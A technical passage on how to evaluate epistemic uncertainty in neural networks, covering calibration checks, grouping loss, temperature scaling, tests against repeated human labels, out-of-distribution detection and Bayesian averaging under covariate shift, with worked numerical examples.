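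The epinet, introduced in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), is one of the better methods. It adds a small network to an ordinary one and feeds the small network a random number or vector along with the input. Each random value produces a different function, so the user can sample functions without training an ensemble. The epinet gave better joint predictions than the alternatives with less computation. The paper also reports that when data are scarce, ensembles do well only if each member has a fixed random function added to it, much as in the ensembles of He and colleagues.

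Joint predictions matter when a system must decide what to explore. In a bandit problem, the system repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and sees only the chosen option's payoff. It has nothing to learn from an option known to pay half the time, but an option whose payoff rate is unknown may turn out to be much better. Separate predictions of each payoff can be identical for these two options. *The Neural Testbed* found that performance in such problems was highly correlated with the quality of joint predictions and not significantly correlated with the quality of separate predictions.

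A joint score combines bias, variance and the relation between errors at different inputs into a single number. It can therefore rank methods, but unlike posterior risk, it does not show the inputs where an estimate is wrong.

### Simulation-based calibration

All comparisons with a reference posterior depend on computing that posterior correctly. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a general check that does not require knowing the exact posterior:

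1. Draw a function from the prior.
2. Simulate a training set from it, including noise.
3. Run the inference method on the training set and draw some number of posterior samples, say nine.
4. Pick a quantity, such as the function's value at one input, and find the rank of the true value among the nine sampled ones.
5. Repeat many times with new functions and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is exact, the true function's value has a one in ten chance of taking each rank among the ten values. This is because, given the training set, the true function and the nine samples are all draws from the same posterior.

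The shape of the histogram also helps diagnose errors. If the approximate posterior is too narrow, the true value falls outside the samples too often, so the lowest and highest ranks are too common. For example, if the posterior is Gaussian and the approximation has half the correct standard deviation, its 90% intervals miss the true value 41% of the time. If the approximate posterior is too wide, the middle ranks are too common. A slope indicates that the samples are systematically too high or too low.

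Wizgall and colleagues applied this check to their reference posteriors. The histograms were flat for all three priors, and 90% intervals contained the target 90% of the time. They also discarded neural-network posteriors whose sampling chains disagreed, and replaced the affected seeds for all three priors. This removed 5.3% of seeds when the training data covered the whole range and 8.6% when they did not.

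A method can produce a flat histogram and still have serious faults. One that ignored the training data and returned draws from the prior would pass, because the true function is also a draw from the prior. Wizgall and colleagues ruled this out by checking that the mean of each reference posterior followed the target closely, with median correlations between 0.94 and 1.00. Another remedy is to rank a different quantity, such as the likelihood of the training data. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) emphasises that the choice of quantity determines which errors the check can detect. If a method returned draws from the prior, the true function would fit the training data far better than almost any of them, so its rank would nearly always be the highest.

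The check also averages over many simulated datasets, so a posterior that is too narrow for some and too wide for others can look better than it is. For neural-network targets, the 90% intervals had an overall coverage of 90.1%, but coverage ranged from 84% to 96% across combinations of dataset, noise pattern and training coverage. Some of that range is due to chance, since each combination had only ten seeds. The check also takes a lot of compute for large networks, because every repetition requires running the inference method again from the start.

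The check validates a method only for targets drawn from the assumed prior. The earlier Gaussian process with too long a length scale would pass, because its inference is exact and the check draws its test functions with that same length scale. Yet its expected squared error on the actual target was more than twice its reported variance.

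## Real data: calibration and repeated human labels

Outside simulations, a test set usually has only one label per input, which is weak evidence of the true probability for that input. Grouping inputs that received the same prediction is more informative. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 70% probability of pneumonia, about 700 of them should have it. A few datasets have dozens of human labels for each input, so researchers can estimate the regret itself.

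### Calibration and how to measure it

A reliability diagram sorts a model's test predictions into bins by confidence, then plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the average confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. A bin with a fifth of the predictions, an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 adds 0.02.

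Binning distorts the ECE. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.6 and half 0.8, and 70% of each half are correct. The errors cancel, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by ten points. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) note in *Beyond calibration* that binning biases the measured calibration error downwards for this reason. Narrow bins can inflate the ECE instead, because they hold fewer predictions and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 0.7 in a bin, the gap will average about 0.04. Two ECE values are therefore comparable only if they use similar bins and sample sizes.

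The usual ECE also checks only the class to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model's probabilities for its top class can match how often that class is correct, while the remaining probability is divided badly among the other classes, which affects the model's regret under log loss.

### What calibration leaves out

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probabilities. Log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) are both proper scoring rules. They penalise every kind of regret, but like any loss they also include the noise.

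Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split any proper score into three parts. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) credits an earlier version of the split to Kull and Flach (2015). For two classes, write q for the model's probability of the positive class, p₀ for the true probability, and c for the average of p₀ over all inputs that receive the same q. For an outcome y of 0 or 1, the squared error is

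E[(q − y)²] = E[(q − c)²] + E[(c − p₀)²] + E[p₀(1 − p₀)]

The terms are, in order, the calibration error, the grouping loss and the noise. The grouping loss measures how much the true probability varies among inputs for which the model gives the same prediction. The average regret is the sum of the calibration error and the grouping loss, but a reliability diagram shows only the calibration error.

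Suppose the true probability is 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, and a model outputs 0.5 everywhere. Half of all outcomes are positive, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its losses split as follows:

| Loss | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |

More than half of this model's loss is regret, and no calibration measure would detect it.

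A model can be calibrated and as accurate as possible but still output the wrong probabilities. For example, suppose a model outputs 0.7 for every input in two equally large groups, whose true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.85. The model is calibrated, and no classifier could be more accurate because it always picks the more probable class. But its probability is off by 0.15 at every input.

Ordinary labels, with only one per input, can still reveal part of the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take inputs with similar confidence, divide them into regions and compare the share of positive labels in each. Suppose a cancer model gives everyone in a group a risk of 0.6, but all the patients in one half have cancer and only 20% in the other. The grouping loss is then at least 0.16 under squared error. The method also corrects for the extra variation that binning creates. The researchers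 used it to find grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, especially on shifted data. The method gives only a lower bound, because it misses variation inside each region. One label per input can therefore show that a model has substantial regret but can't rule it out.

### Temperature scaling and Bayesian averaging

The standard way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and co-authors popularised in 2017. It divides all of a trained network's logits by one number T, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out examples. This temperature acts on the outputs and is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior. With T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2 and the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

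With two classes, inputs that have the same confidence before temperature scaling also have the same confidence afterwards, so scaling can reduce the calibration error but not the grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove this for every method that recalibrates a model using only its output. The best such method replaces q with c, which leaves the grouping loss unchanged.

Averaging over several functions can reduce both. Two images with the same confidence under one network may get different confidences from an ensemble if its members make similar predictions for one image but not the other. In the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues, the ensemble was also more accurate than the single network, although the single network was trained without augmentation. Changing the single network's temperature could not have improved its accuracy.

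Evidence from current networks is less direct. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by training small additional matrices. The paper averages predictions along a curve of good solutions. On five datasets, giving every point on the curve equal weight reduced overconfidence, but weighting the points by their posterior probability reduced performance to that of a single solution. According to the paper, training had already fitted the whole curve to the data, so the posterior weights counted the data twice. The benefit thus came from combining different functions, and using Bayes' rule to choose their weights did not help.

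Averaging can also spoil calibration. Suppose two calibrated models rely on independent evidence, both classes are equally common, and each model gives a case a probability of 0.8. The combined evidence implies 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94, but the average is still 0.8. An ensemble may therefore need its own temperature scaling. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that scaling the members one at a time can improve their individual calibration without improving the ensemble's. It also found that the best temperature for the ensemble as a whole was nearly the same whether it was applied before or after averaging.

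If the only problem is that a network's confidence is too high on average, temperature scaling fixes it by fitting one extra number. Bayesian averaging takes more computation, so it is worth using only if it can distinguish between inputs to which a single network gives the same confidence. For large fine-tuned models, it is still unclear how much Bayesian averaging improves on a single network with a well-chosen temperature.

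### Hypothesis tests for regions of the input space

Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, propose testing calibration separately in different parts of the input space, because a calibration error averaged over a whole test set doesn't show which predictions to trust. They work with networks that have one input and one output.

The method first divides the input range into candidate regions. To do this, it trains two approximate posteriors for the same network, one with a sampler related to HMC and one with a method that needs less computation. At each test input, it measures the distance between their predictive distributions, assuming they will differ most where training data are missing. It then smooths these distances and splits the range where they become large. It raises the threshold for splitting until nearly every region contains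 a minimum number of test points.

The second step is a hypothesis test in each region. With S test points, predicted means μₛ and predicted standard deviations σₛ, the main test statistic is

A = (1/S) Σₛ ((yₛ − μₛ) / σₛ)²

If the predictions are Gaussian and correct, A is close to one. With 200 points and a significance level of 1%, the test accepts values between about 0.76 and 1.28. A higher value means the error bars are too narrow or the predictions are biased, and a lower value means the error bars are too wide. Another test counts how many outcomes fall inside the 95% intervals and doesn't assume the predictions are Gaussian.

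In one experiment, the target was x³ plus noise with a variance of 9. Training inputs ranged from −5 to 5, with the middle 30% removed, and the 2,400 test inputs ranged from −6 to 6. Both tests rejected every method's predictions beyond ±5. In the central gap, two of the four faster methods passed, so distance from the training data doesn't always predict a test's outcome.

Passing the test does not imply low regret, because noise can hide the error. If a prediction in this experiment were off by 1 throughout a region, the expected value of A would be 10/9, and a test with 200 points would accept the prediction more than 90% of the time. Testing ten regions at the 1% level also gives a 10% chance of rejecting at least one even when the predictions are correct.

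A greater obstacle is that the tests need labelled outcomes in every region. They could reject the predictions beyond ±5 only because there were labelled test points there. With ten inputs, splitting each input's range in two gives 1,024 regions, and 200 points in each would require over 200,000 labelled examples. Walker and colleagues leave the extension to several inputs for future work, and describe their proposal as a first step towards an approval process for Bayesian models.

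### Regret measured with repeated labels

If many people label the same image, the share who choose each label estimates p₀ at that image, and we can use this estimate to compute the regret. If 90% of annotators choose "cat" and a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats under log loss. The regret is zero under a loss that counts only wrong guesses, because "cat" is still the label the model gives the highest probability.

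Paplhám and colleagues used data with repeated human labels to compare fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, SWAG, SNGP, last-layer Laplace and evidential networks. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The DCIC collection has eight sets of images, covering subjects such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, each with several guesses of the person's age.

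Fifty labels per image are enough to make sampling error small. On an image that splits annotators between two classes, a perfect model would appear to have a regret of about 0.01 nats. With five labels, this would be about 0.1 nats, which is no longer negligible compared with the average regret of 0.34 nats for a CIFAR-10 network trained on 45,000 images.

To score a method, Paplhám and colleagues rank the test inputs by the method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty and reject the most uncertain ones first. They compute the average regret of the accepted inputs at every level of rejection, average over the levels, and rescale the result so that zero means a perfect ordering and one a random ordering. Selective prediction works the same way but uses the total expected loss, or risk, instead of the regret.

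The rescaled area measures only how well a method orders its own regret. Under log loss, the evidential network did best on CIFAR-10H, with an area of 0.15 compared with 0.48 for the deep ensemble. Before rescaling, the evidential network's area was the largest, at six times the ensemble's, because its regret was much higher. Under the Brier score, its ordering ranked thirteenth out of fourteen. Anyone choosing a method has to decide on the loss first, and needs the unscaled regret as well as the ordering.

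Surprisingly, for thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric estimate ordered the CIFAR-10H images by log-loss regret slightly better than the epistemic estimate did. For the deep ensemble, the areas were 0.45 and 0.48 respectively. This weakens the case that posterior spread is especially good at locating a network's errors. It probably happened because these networks also had the most regret on ambiguous images. The rank correlation between the true noise and the true regret was 0.87.

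### When to reject a prediction

Which score should decide whether a system makes a prediction or passes the case to a person? Paplhám and colleagues consider a user who wants to accept as many inputs as possible while keeping both the average risk and the average regret of the accepted inputs below set limits. Write A for the true aleatoric part at an input (the Bayes risk) and E for the regret, so that the risk is A + E. They prove that the best rule accepts an input when

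(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

with λ between one half and one.

The range of λ follows from giving each limit a weight. If risk has weight u and regret has weight v, the penalty for accepting an input is u(A + E) + vE, or uA + (u + v)E. Dividing by 2u + v gives the rule above, with λ = (u + v)/(2u + v). A user who cares only about risk has v = 0 and λ = 1/2, which is ordinary selective prediction. A user who cares only about regret has u = 0 and λ = 1, which is the rule from *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*. The noise A never gets more weight than the regret E because E counts towards both limits.

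The choice of λ can reverse a decision. Suppose annotators split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one image and the model predicts the same split, so A is 0.69 nats and E is zero. On a second image, all annotators choose "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, so A is zero and E is 0.60 nats. Selective prediction rejects the first image before the second. A λ above 0.54 reverses this order, because a better model could improve only the second prediction.

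The theorem uses the true values of A and E, which nobody knows when deploying a system, and the estimates were poor substitutes. On two DCIC sets where risk and regret order the images differently, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was typically only 4% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate on one set and 9% closer on the other. So far, separating the two kinds of uncertainty has brought little practical benefit for rejecting inputs.

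### Selective prediction and active learning as substitute tests

Selective prediction needs only one label per input, so researchers often use it to evaluate epistemic uncertainty. Active learning is another common test. The model chooses which inputs people should label next, and a method scores well if the retrained model is accurate. Paplhám and colleagues ranked the methods by each test and computed the rank correlations with the ranking by regret:

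| Data | Training labels | Selective prediction | Active learning | Share of risk that is regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | One per image | 0.96 | 0.18 | 69% |
| APPA-REAL | All annotators | 0.92 | −0.08 | 35% |
| DCIC, median | All annotators | 0.81 | −0.06 | 37% |
| Treeversity#6 (in DCIC) | One per image | 0.98 | Not reported | 59% |
| Treeversity#6 (in DCIC) | All annotators | 0.25 | 0.09 | 23% |

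The DCIC medians exclude three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much between training runs. Out-of-distribution detection, another popular test, agreed with regret about as poorly as active learning did on CIFAR-10H.

Selective prediction is a good substitute when most of the risk is regret, because the inputs with the highest risk usually also have the highest regret. On CIFAR-10H, risk and regret had a rank correlation of 0.99. But on Treeversity#6, training on all the annotators' answers brought the networks closer to the target, which left mostly noise in the risk, and the agreement between the two rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.25. Selective prediction may therefore become a less useful test of epistemic uncertainty as models improve, and a user with only one label per input cannot easily tell when this has happened.

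It can also fail to separate good estimates from bad ones. Wang and colleagues compared six uncertainty measures on CIFAR-10, averaging over six kinds of model. The area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate ranged only from 0.976 to 0.982, partly because the models were already accurate without rejecting anything. Mutual information ranked fifth, even though it equals the expected regret under log loss. Accuracy counts all wrong guesses equally, so a different uncertainty measure is appropriate for it.

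A more basic reason active learning fails as a substitute is that the input with the highest regret may not be the best one to label. The best one is the input whose label most reduces the retrained model's regret over all inputs. An unusual image can have very high regret, but correcting the model's prediction for it may help with few others. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by choosing images according to their true regret. With one label per image, this gave lower accuracy than random choice in every run on six of seven DCIC sets, though it did better than random choice on APPA-REAL. A perfect estimate of regret could therefore score poorly in an active-learning benchmark.

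Another comparison on CIFAR-10 used 31 ways of choosing images for the same network. Under log loss, success at active learning correlated at 0.76 with low average regret in the retrained models, but only at 0.17 with how well the epistemic estimate ranked that regret. Success at active learning therefore mainly reflected the quality of the resulting model.

### Is annotator disagreement the right target?

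For some tasks, such as predicting how old a person looks, the target is the distribution of annotators' answers. But if a model has to predict the person's actual age, those answers are only evidence about the target, and all of them may be too low.

The difference can be large in medicine. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, but only 10% of radiologists diagnose it from the image. A model that outputs 10% has zero regret against the radiologists and a regret of 0.15 nats against the disease. Collecting more opinions would make the estimate of the radiologists' diagnosis rate more precise, but it wouldn't correct the error they share. A model can therefore pass a test against repeated labels even if it has learned the annotators' mistakes.

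Disagreement also depends on what the annotators can see. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so two people may disagree about an animal that both would recognise in a larger photograph. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado formalise this by adding a variable for the full state of the world, with π for the probability of the outcome given that state. The noise then splits again:

E[p₀(1 − p₀)] = E[(p₀ − π)²] + E[π(1 − π)]

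The first term is uncertainty that better inputs could remove, and the second is uncertainty that would remain even with complete information. More labelled examples of the same small images would reduce neither term, so both are aleatoric for a model restricted to those images. Someone who could get a sharper image would consider the first term reducible.

Another difficulty with CIFAR-10H is that the networks were trained on a different kind of label from the one used in the test. If ambiguous images were left out of CIFAR-10, as Aitchison argued, the training labels contain less disagreement than the answers of individual annotators. In the earlier example, where curation raises the probability of "cat" from 80% to 98.5%, a network that learned the curated probability perfectly would have a regret of 0.35 nats against the individual annotators. Some of the regret on CIFAR-10H may therefore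 reflect a difference between two labelling procedures, which could not be detected from a posterior over functions fitted to the curated labels. Training on all the annotators' answers removes this mismatch. In the DCIC experiments, it lowered the median share of risk that was regret from 59% to 37%, although those answers also gave the networks more information about each image.

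## Real data: out-of-distribution detection

Few datasets come with dozens of labels per input, so most researchers who evaluate epistemic uncertainty use a test that needs no labels for the new inputs. They train a network on one dataset, such as images of animals and vehicles, and then give it inputs from another, such as photographs of house numbers. The training data contain nothing like these photographs, so a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be higher for them than for test images from the first dataset.

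### How the test works

The researcher computes the epistemic estimate for familiar inputs, which are held out from the training distribution, and for foreign inputs, which come from outside it. A detector flags every input whose estimate exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more foreign inputs. The usual measure, AUROC, is the area under the curve that plots the share of foreign inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged across all thresholds.

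AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three foreign ones score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the foreign input scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

A detector's usefulness depends on how common foreign inputs are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose a detector catches 95% of foreign inputs and flags 5% of familiar ones. If one input in a thousand is foreign, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

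### What theory predicts far from the data

Matthias Hein and co-authors proved in 2019 that the confidence of a ReLU classifier approaches one in almost every direction away from the training data. Kristiadi and co-authors' 2020 result on Gaussian weights, described earlier with the Laplace approximation, is the main theoretical argument that a Bayesian treatment helps. If the logit at a large distance d is roughly ad and its standard deviation roughly bd, the corrected logit has this limit:

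ad / √(1 + πb²d²/8) → 1.6 a/b

The confidence levels off at 0.69 if b is twice a, and at 0.96 if b is half of a. An out-of-distribution input can therefore still receive higher confidence than an ambiguous image from the training distribution.

The size of b depends on the prior, because the data barely constrain the function this far from the training inputs. Francesco D'Angelo and Christian Henning argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) that even an exact posterior need not become more uncertain on out-of-distribution inputs.

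The infinitely wide ReLU network gives a simple example. Without bias terms, its kernel for inputs of any length is ‖x‖‖x′‖k₀, where k₀ depends only on the angle between them and equals one when the angle is zero. After one noise-free observation at x, the posterior variance at cx, for any positive c, is

c²‖x‖² − (c‖x‖²)² / ‖x‖² = 0

An image a hundred times brighter than the training image would have no epistemic uncertainty, because every function in this prior satisfies f(cx) = c f(x), so observing f(x) fixes the function along the whole line. Bias terms weaken the effect, but the prior still determines how uncertainty changes with distance.

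A prior with the squared-exponential kernel from the earlier examples would help with detection, because the variance returns to its prior level a few length scales from the data. But it would also make the network uncertain about a familiar animal against an unfamiliar background. A prior that lets the network ignore backgrounds will make it confident on some foreign inputs.

### Bayesian scores with small training sets

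In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) tested Bayesian detection with at most 5,000 training images, where it should help most. They drew 500 networks from each approximate posterior. For networks trained on MNIST digits, the out-of-distribution images showed clothing, Japanese characters, letters from 50 alphabets, and the letters A to I in various fonts. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they showed house numbers, the classes of CIFAR-100, scenes and textures.

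They compared the entropy of the prediction, the mutual information and the largest logit, which should be small for foreign inputs. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four foreign datasets:

| Score | MNIST, 500 images | MNIST, 5,000 images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Entropy, posterior predictive | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mutual information | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
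| Largest logit, ordinary network | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Largest logit, averaged over posterior | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Averaging over the posterior improved detection with both the entropy and the largest logit in every column. With 500 digits, the ordinary network was usually more certain about letters from the 50 alphabets than about digits, so its AUROC was 0.15.

Part of this gain may come from regularisation. Raina and Schmah tuned the prior of the Bayesian network on MNIST but trained the ordinary network by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior. With 500 images, the Bayesian network was also much more accurate, at 92.6% against 84.2%. On CIFAR-10, where both kinds of network started from weights trained on a much larger image collection, the gain was only one or two hundredths.

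The results also do not favour epistemic uncertainty specifically. On CIFAR-10, mutual information, the only purely epistemic score in the table, did much worse than the ordinary network's entropy. On textures, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.96 for entropy. The prior in the CIFAR-10 experiment was centred on the pre-trained weights, so the sampled networks may have been too similar for their disagreement to be informative.

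### The ideal detector is a ratio of densities

Write p_id(x) for the density of familiar inputs and p_ood(x) for the density of foreign ones. Flagging a small region around x catches foreign inputs in proportion to p_ood(x) and causes false alarms in proportion to p_id(x). To catch as many foreign inputs as possible for a given number of false alarms, a detector should therefore begin with the regions where the ratio

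s(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

is highest. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. As Paplhám and colleagues point out, it means that no other score can have a higher AUROC.

The ratio doesn't depend on the target function or the network's prediction. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and foreign inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. The ratio is zero below 0.5, one between 0.5 and 1, and infinite above 1, so the ideal detector flags the inputs above 1 first. If the target is a straight line and the network has learned it exactly, the regret at inputs above 1 is zero. If the target oscillates at inputs between 0 and 0.2 too quickly for the network to fit, the regret is highest at those inputs, which the ideal detector flags last.

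Li and co-authors (2025) argue more generally that a supervised classifier's uncertainty does not determine whether an input is foreign. As Paplhám and colleagues summarise it, part of their argument is that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as training data accumulate, while the density ratio stays the same. In the example, enough data shrinks the epistemic uncertainty to zero at both 0.7 and 0.3, although an input at 0.7 may be foreign and an input at 0.3 cannot be, however much data there is.

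The ratio also changes with the choice of foreign dataset, even though the network and its posterior stay the same. So no single epistemic estimate can be ideal for every version of the test.

Paplhám and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice by ranking their fourteen methods twice, once by how well they detected foreign images and once by how well they ordered the regret. On CIFAR-10H under log loss, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the foreign images came from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10, and 0.04 when they came from less similar datasets. Random variation between training runs does not explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93. The two detection rankings had a correlation of 0.92.

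With only fourteen methods, however, these correlations are imprecise. If the methods are treated as a random sample, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.65. The correlation also depends on the loss and the data. On CIFAR-10H, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 under the Brier score and a loss that counts wrong guesses. On the APPA-REAL faces, it was 0.64 when the foreign images were drawings, dolls and animals, and 0.47 when they were general photographs. Success at detection is therefore weak evidence about regret, though it is somewhat informative on some data.

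### Red wine and white wine

The wine experiment by Wizgall and colleagues shows more directly how a method can pass the test without estimating its uncertainty well. They trained methods on white wines described by eleven chemical measurements, then used the methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty to separate red wines from held-out white ones. As in the rest of their benchmark, they generated the outcomes themselves, so they could compare these estimates with the correct values.

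Red wines are mostly far from white wines in these measurements, so a simple score, the Mahalanobis distance, can detect the red wines without any network. It measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, in units of the data's spread in each direction. To remove this shortcut, Wizgall and colleagues sorted the wines into 20 bins by distance and kept equal numbers of red and white wines in each bin, which left about 134 of each colour.

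| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On the full set of wines, none of the uncertainty methods in the table beat plain distance. After matching, the Gaussian process methods did little better than chance, and the deep ensemble did best. The matched red wines still differed from the white ones in their combinations of measurements, with much less sulphur dioxide and somewhat more acidity, so the trained classifier could still separate them.

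When the outcomes came from a Gaussian process, Wizgall and colleagues could calculate the true posterior variance exactly and use it as a perfect epistemic estimate. Its median was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the matched white ones, but it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.643. The trained classifier scored higher, at 0.954, because it learned what distinguishes the two kinds of wine, including differences that have little effect on uncertainty about the outcome.

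The ensemble detected the matched red wines about as well as the true variance did, but its estimates were less accurate among white wines. After controlling for distance, the ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.37 with the true variance, compared with 0.90 for the variational Gaussian process. The correlation between ranking the methods by detection and ranking them by expected regret was about 0.78 when all wines were included, but only about 0.28 after matching. The experiment covers one pair of datasets and few matched wines, so the exact figures may not carry over, but it shows that the choice of foreign inputs can determine which method performs best.

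### When detection itself is the aim

The test is still appropriate when someone needs a detector, and Wizgall and colleagues accept it for that purpose. Suppose a hospital's pneumonia network receives an X-ray of a hand by mistake. It makes little sense to ask how far the network's prediction is from the target, because the image contains no evidence about pneumonia. The hospital just wants the system to reject the image.

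An out-of-distribution detector doesn't have to be Bayesian. The wine results suggest comparing any epistemic estimate with a plain distance score, and with a trained classifier if examples of the foreign inputs are available. But a classifier trained on one kind of foreign input may miss another.

Separating an epistemic estimate from the noise can help detection. For a last-layer Laplace approximation with spectral normalisation, adding the noise estimate to the score lowered the AUROC on all wines from 0.982 to 0.735. The noise varied considerably among the white wines, which probably hid the difference between white and red. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the entropy of the whole prediction beat mutual information, so users have to test which score works better for each application.

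Many systems need to reject out-of-distribution inputs and also avoid errors on in-distribution ones. Paplhám and colleagues note that the density ratio is no longer the ideal score when a task combines detection with classification. A test for such a system should therefore measure performance on the combined task.

### Why averaging can lose accuracy on shifted inputs

Some systems have to make predictions on unfamiliar inputs instead of rejecting them. Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a new distribution but the target function stays the same, as when a camera starts to produce noisier pictures. In the 2021 HMC study, the sampled posterior did well on ordinary images but badly on corrupted ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). In their most striking case, which used the most heavily pixelated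 CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average had an accuracy of 44%, compared with 69% for a single trained network. On clean images, the Bayesian average was more than five points better.

Pixels near the edge of MNIST images illustrate the cause:

1. Some of these pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight w on such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood.
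2. If the prior makes w independent of the other weights u, the posterior is proportional to p(w) × p(u) p(D | u). The posterior of w is therefore the same as its prior.
3. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls w to zero, because nothing in the data pulls it elsewhere.
4. A noisy test image gives the pixel some value x. The ordinary network still ignores it, but every network drawn from the posterior adds a different random number wx to the input of a hidden unit.

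The effect adds up over many pixels. If 100 such pixels each have noise with standard deviation 1, and the weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 1 to each hidden unit.

Averaging over the posterior does not remove this disturbance, because the hidden units are nonlinear. For example, a ReLU unit that should receive zero should also output zero, but adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to its input raises its average output to 0.4. In a model that is linear in its weights, such as Gaussian process regression, the disturbances would cancel and the average would match the prediction of the most probable function.

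The problem extends beyond black pixels. If two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image, the data constrain only the sum of their weights. The difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior spread, so an image where the pixels differ receives a random contribution of (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any linear combination of inputs that is constant in training. For convolutional networks, the combination must be constant across all the small patches that the first layer processes.

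They tested this by adding noise to MNIST images in the 50 directions where the training images vary least. The noise reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but hardly affected the single network. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation reduced the accuracy of both about equally. The Bayesian networks remained competitive when the digits were shifted or rotated, which largely preserves the relations between pixels. The experiments used small networks and a single HMC chain of 100 steps, which probably covered only part of the posterior, but the proofs apply to the exact posterior.

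A deep ensemble avoids the problem because weight decay pulls the unconstrained weights to zero in every member. This makes its predictions more robust, but it also stops the members from disagreeing about the unfamiliar pixels. The disagreement among the Bayesian networks could help with detection, even though it harms accuracy. It is justified given the prior, since the training data contain no information about those pixels. The fault is in the prior, which makes a corner pixel as likely to matter as any other.

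Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. Constructing it requires no labels. With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles on several kinds of shift, though they still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The prior assumes that whatever stayed constant in training is irrelevant to the target. This is reasonable for camera noise but could be wrong for, say, a sign of disease that no patient in the training data had.

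### When every plausible function relies on the same cue

Unconstrained weights make functions differ in details that may not matter. Functions can also agree because they all rely on the same misleading cue, and then the posterior spread does not reveal the problem.

Suppose all the pneumonia X-rays in the training data came from a hospital that places a metal marker in the corner of its images, and no other X-rays have the marker. A rule based on the marker and a rule based on the lungs fit the labels equally well, so the data don't change their relative probabilities. If the prior makes the marker rule 999 times as probable as the lung rule, the posterior predictive gives a healthy patient at that hospital a 99.9% probability of pneumonia. The mutual information is 0.011 bits, but if the lung rule is the target, the regret is about 10 bits.

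Out-of-distribution detection may not help either. The training data contain many markers and many healthy lungs, and only the combination is new. The matched red wines also differed mainly in their combinations of measurements, and distance scores could hardly detect them.

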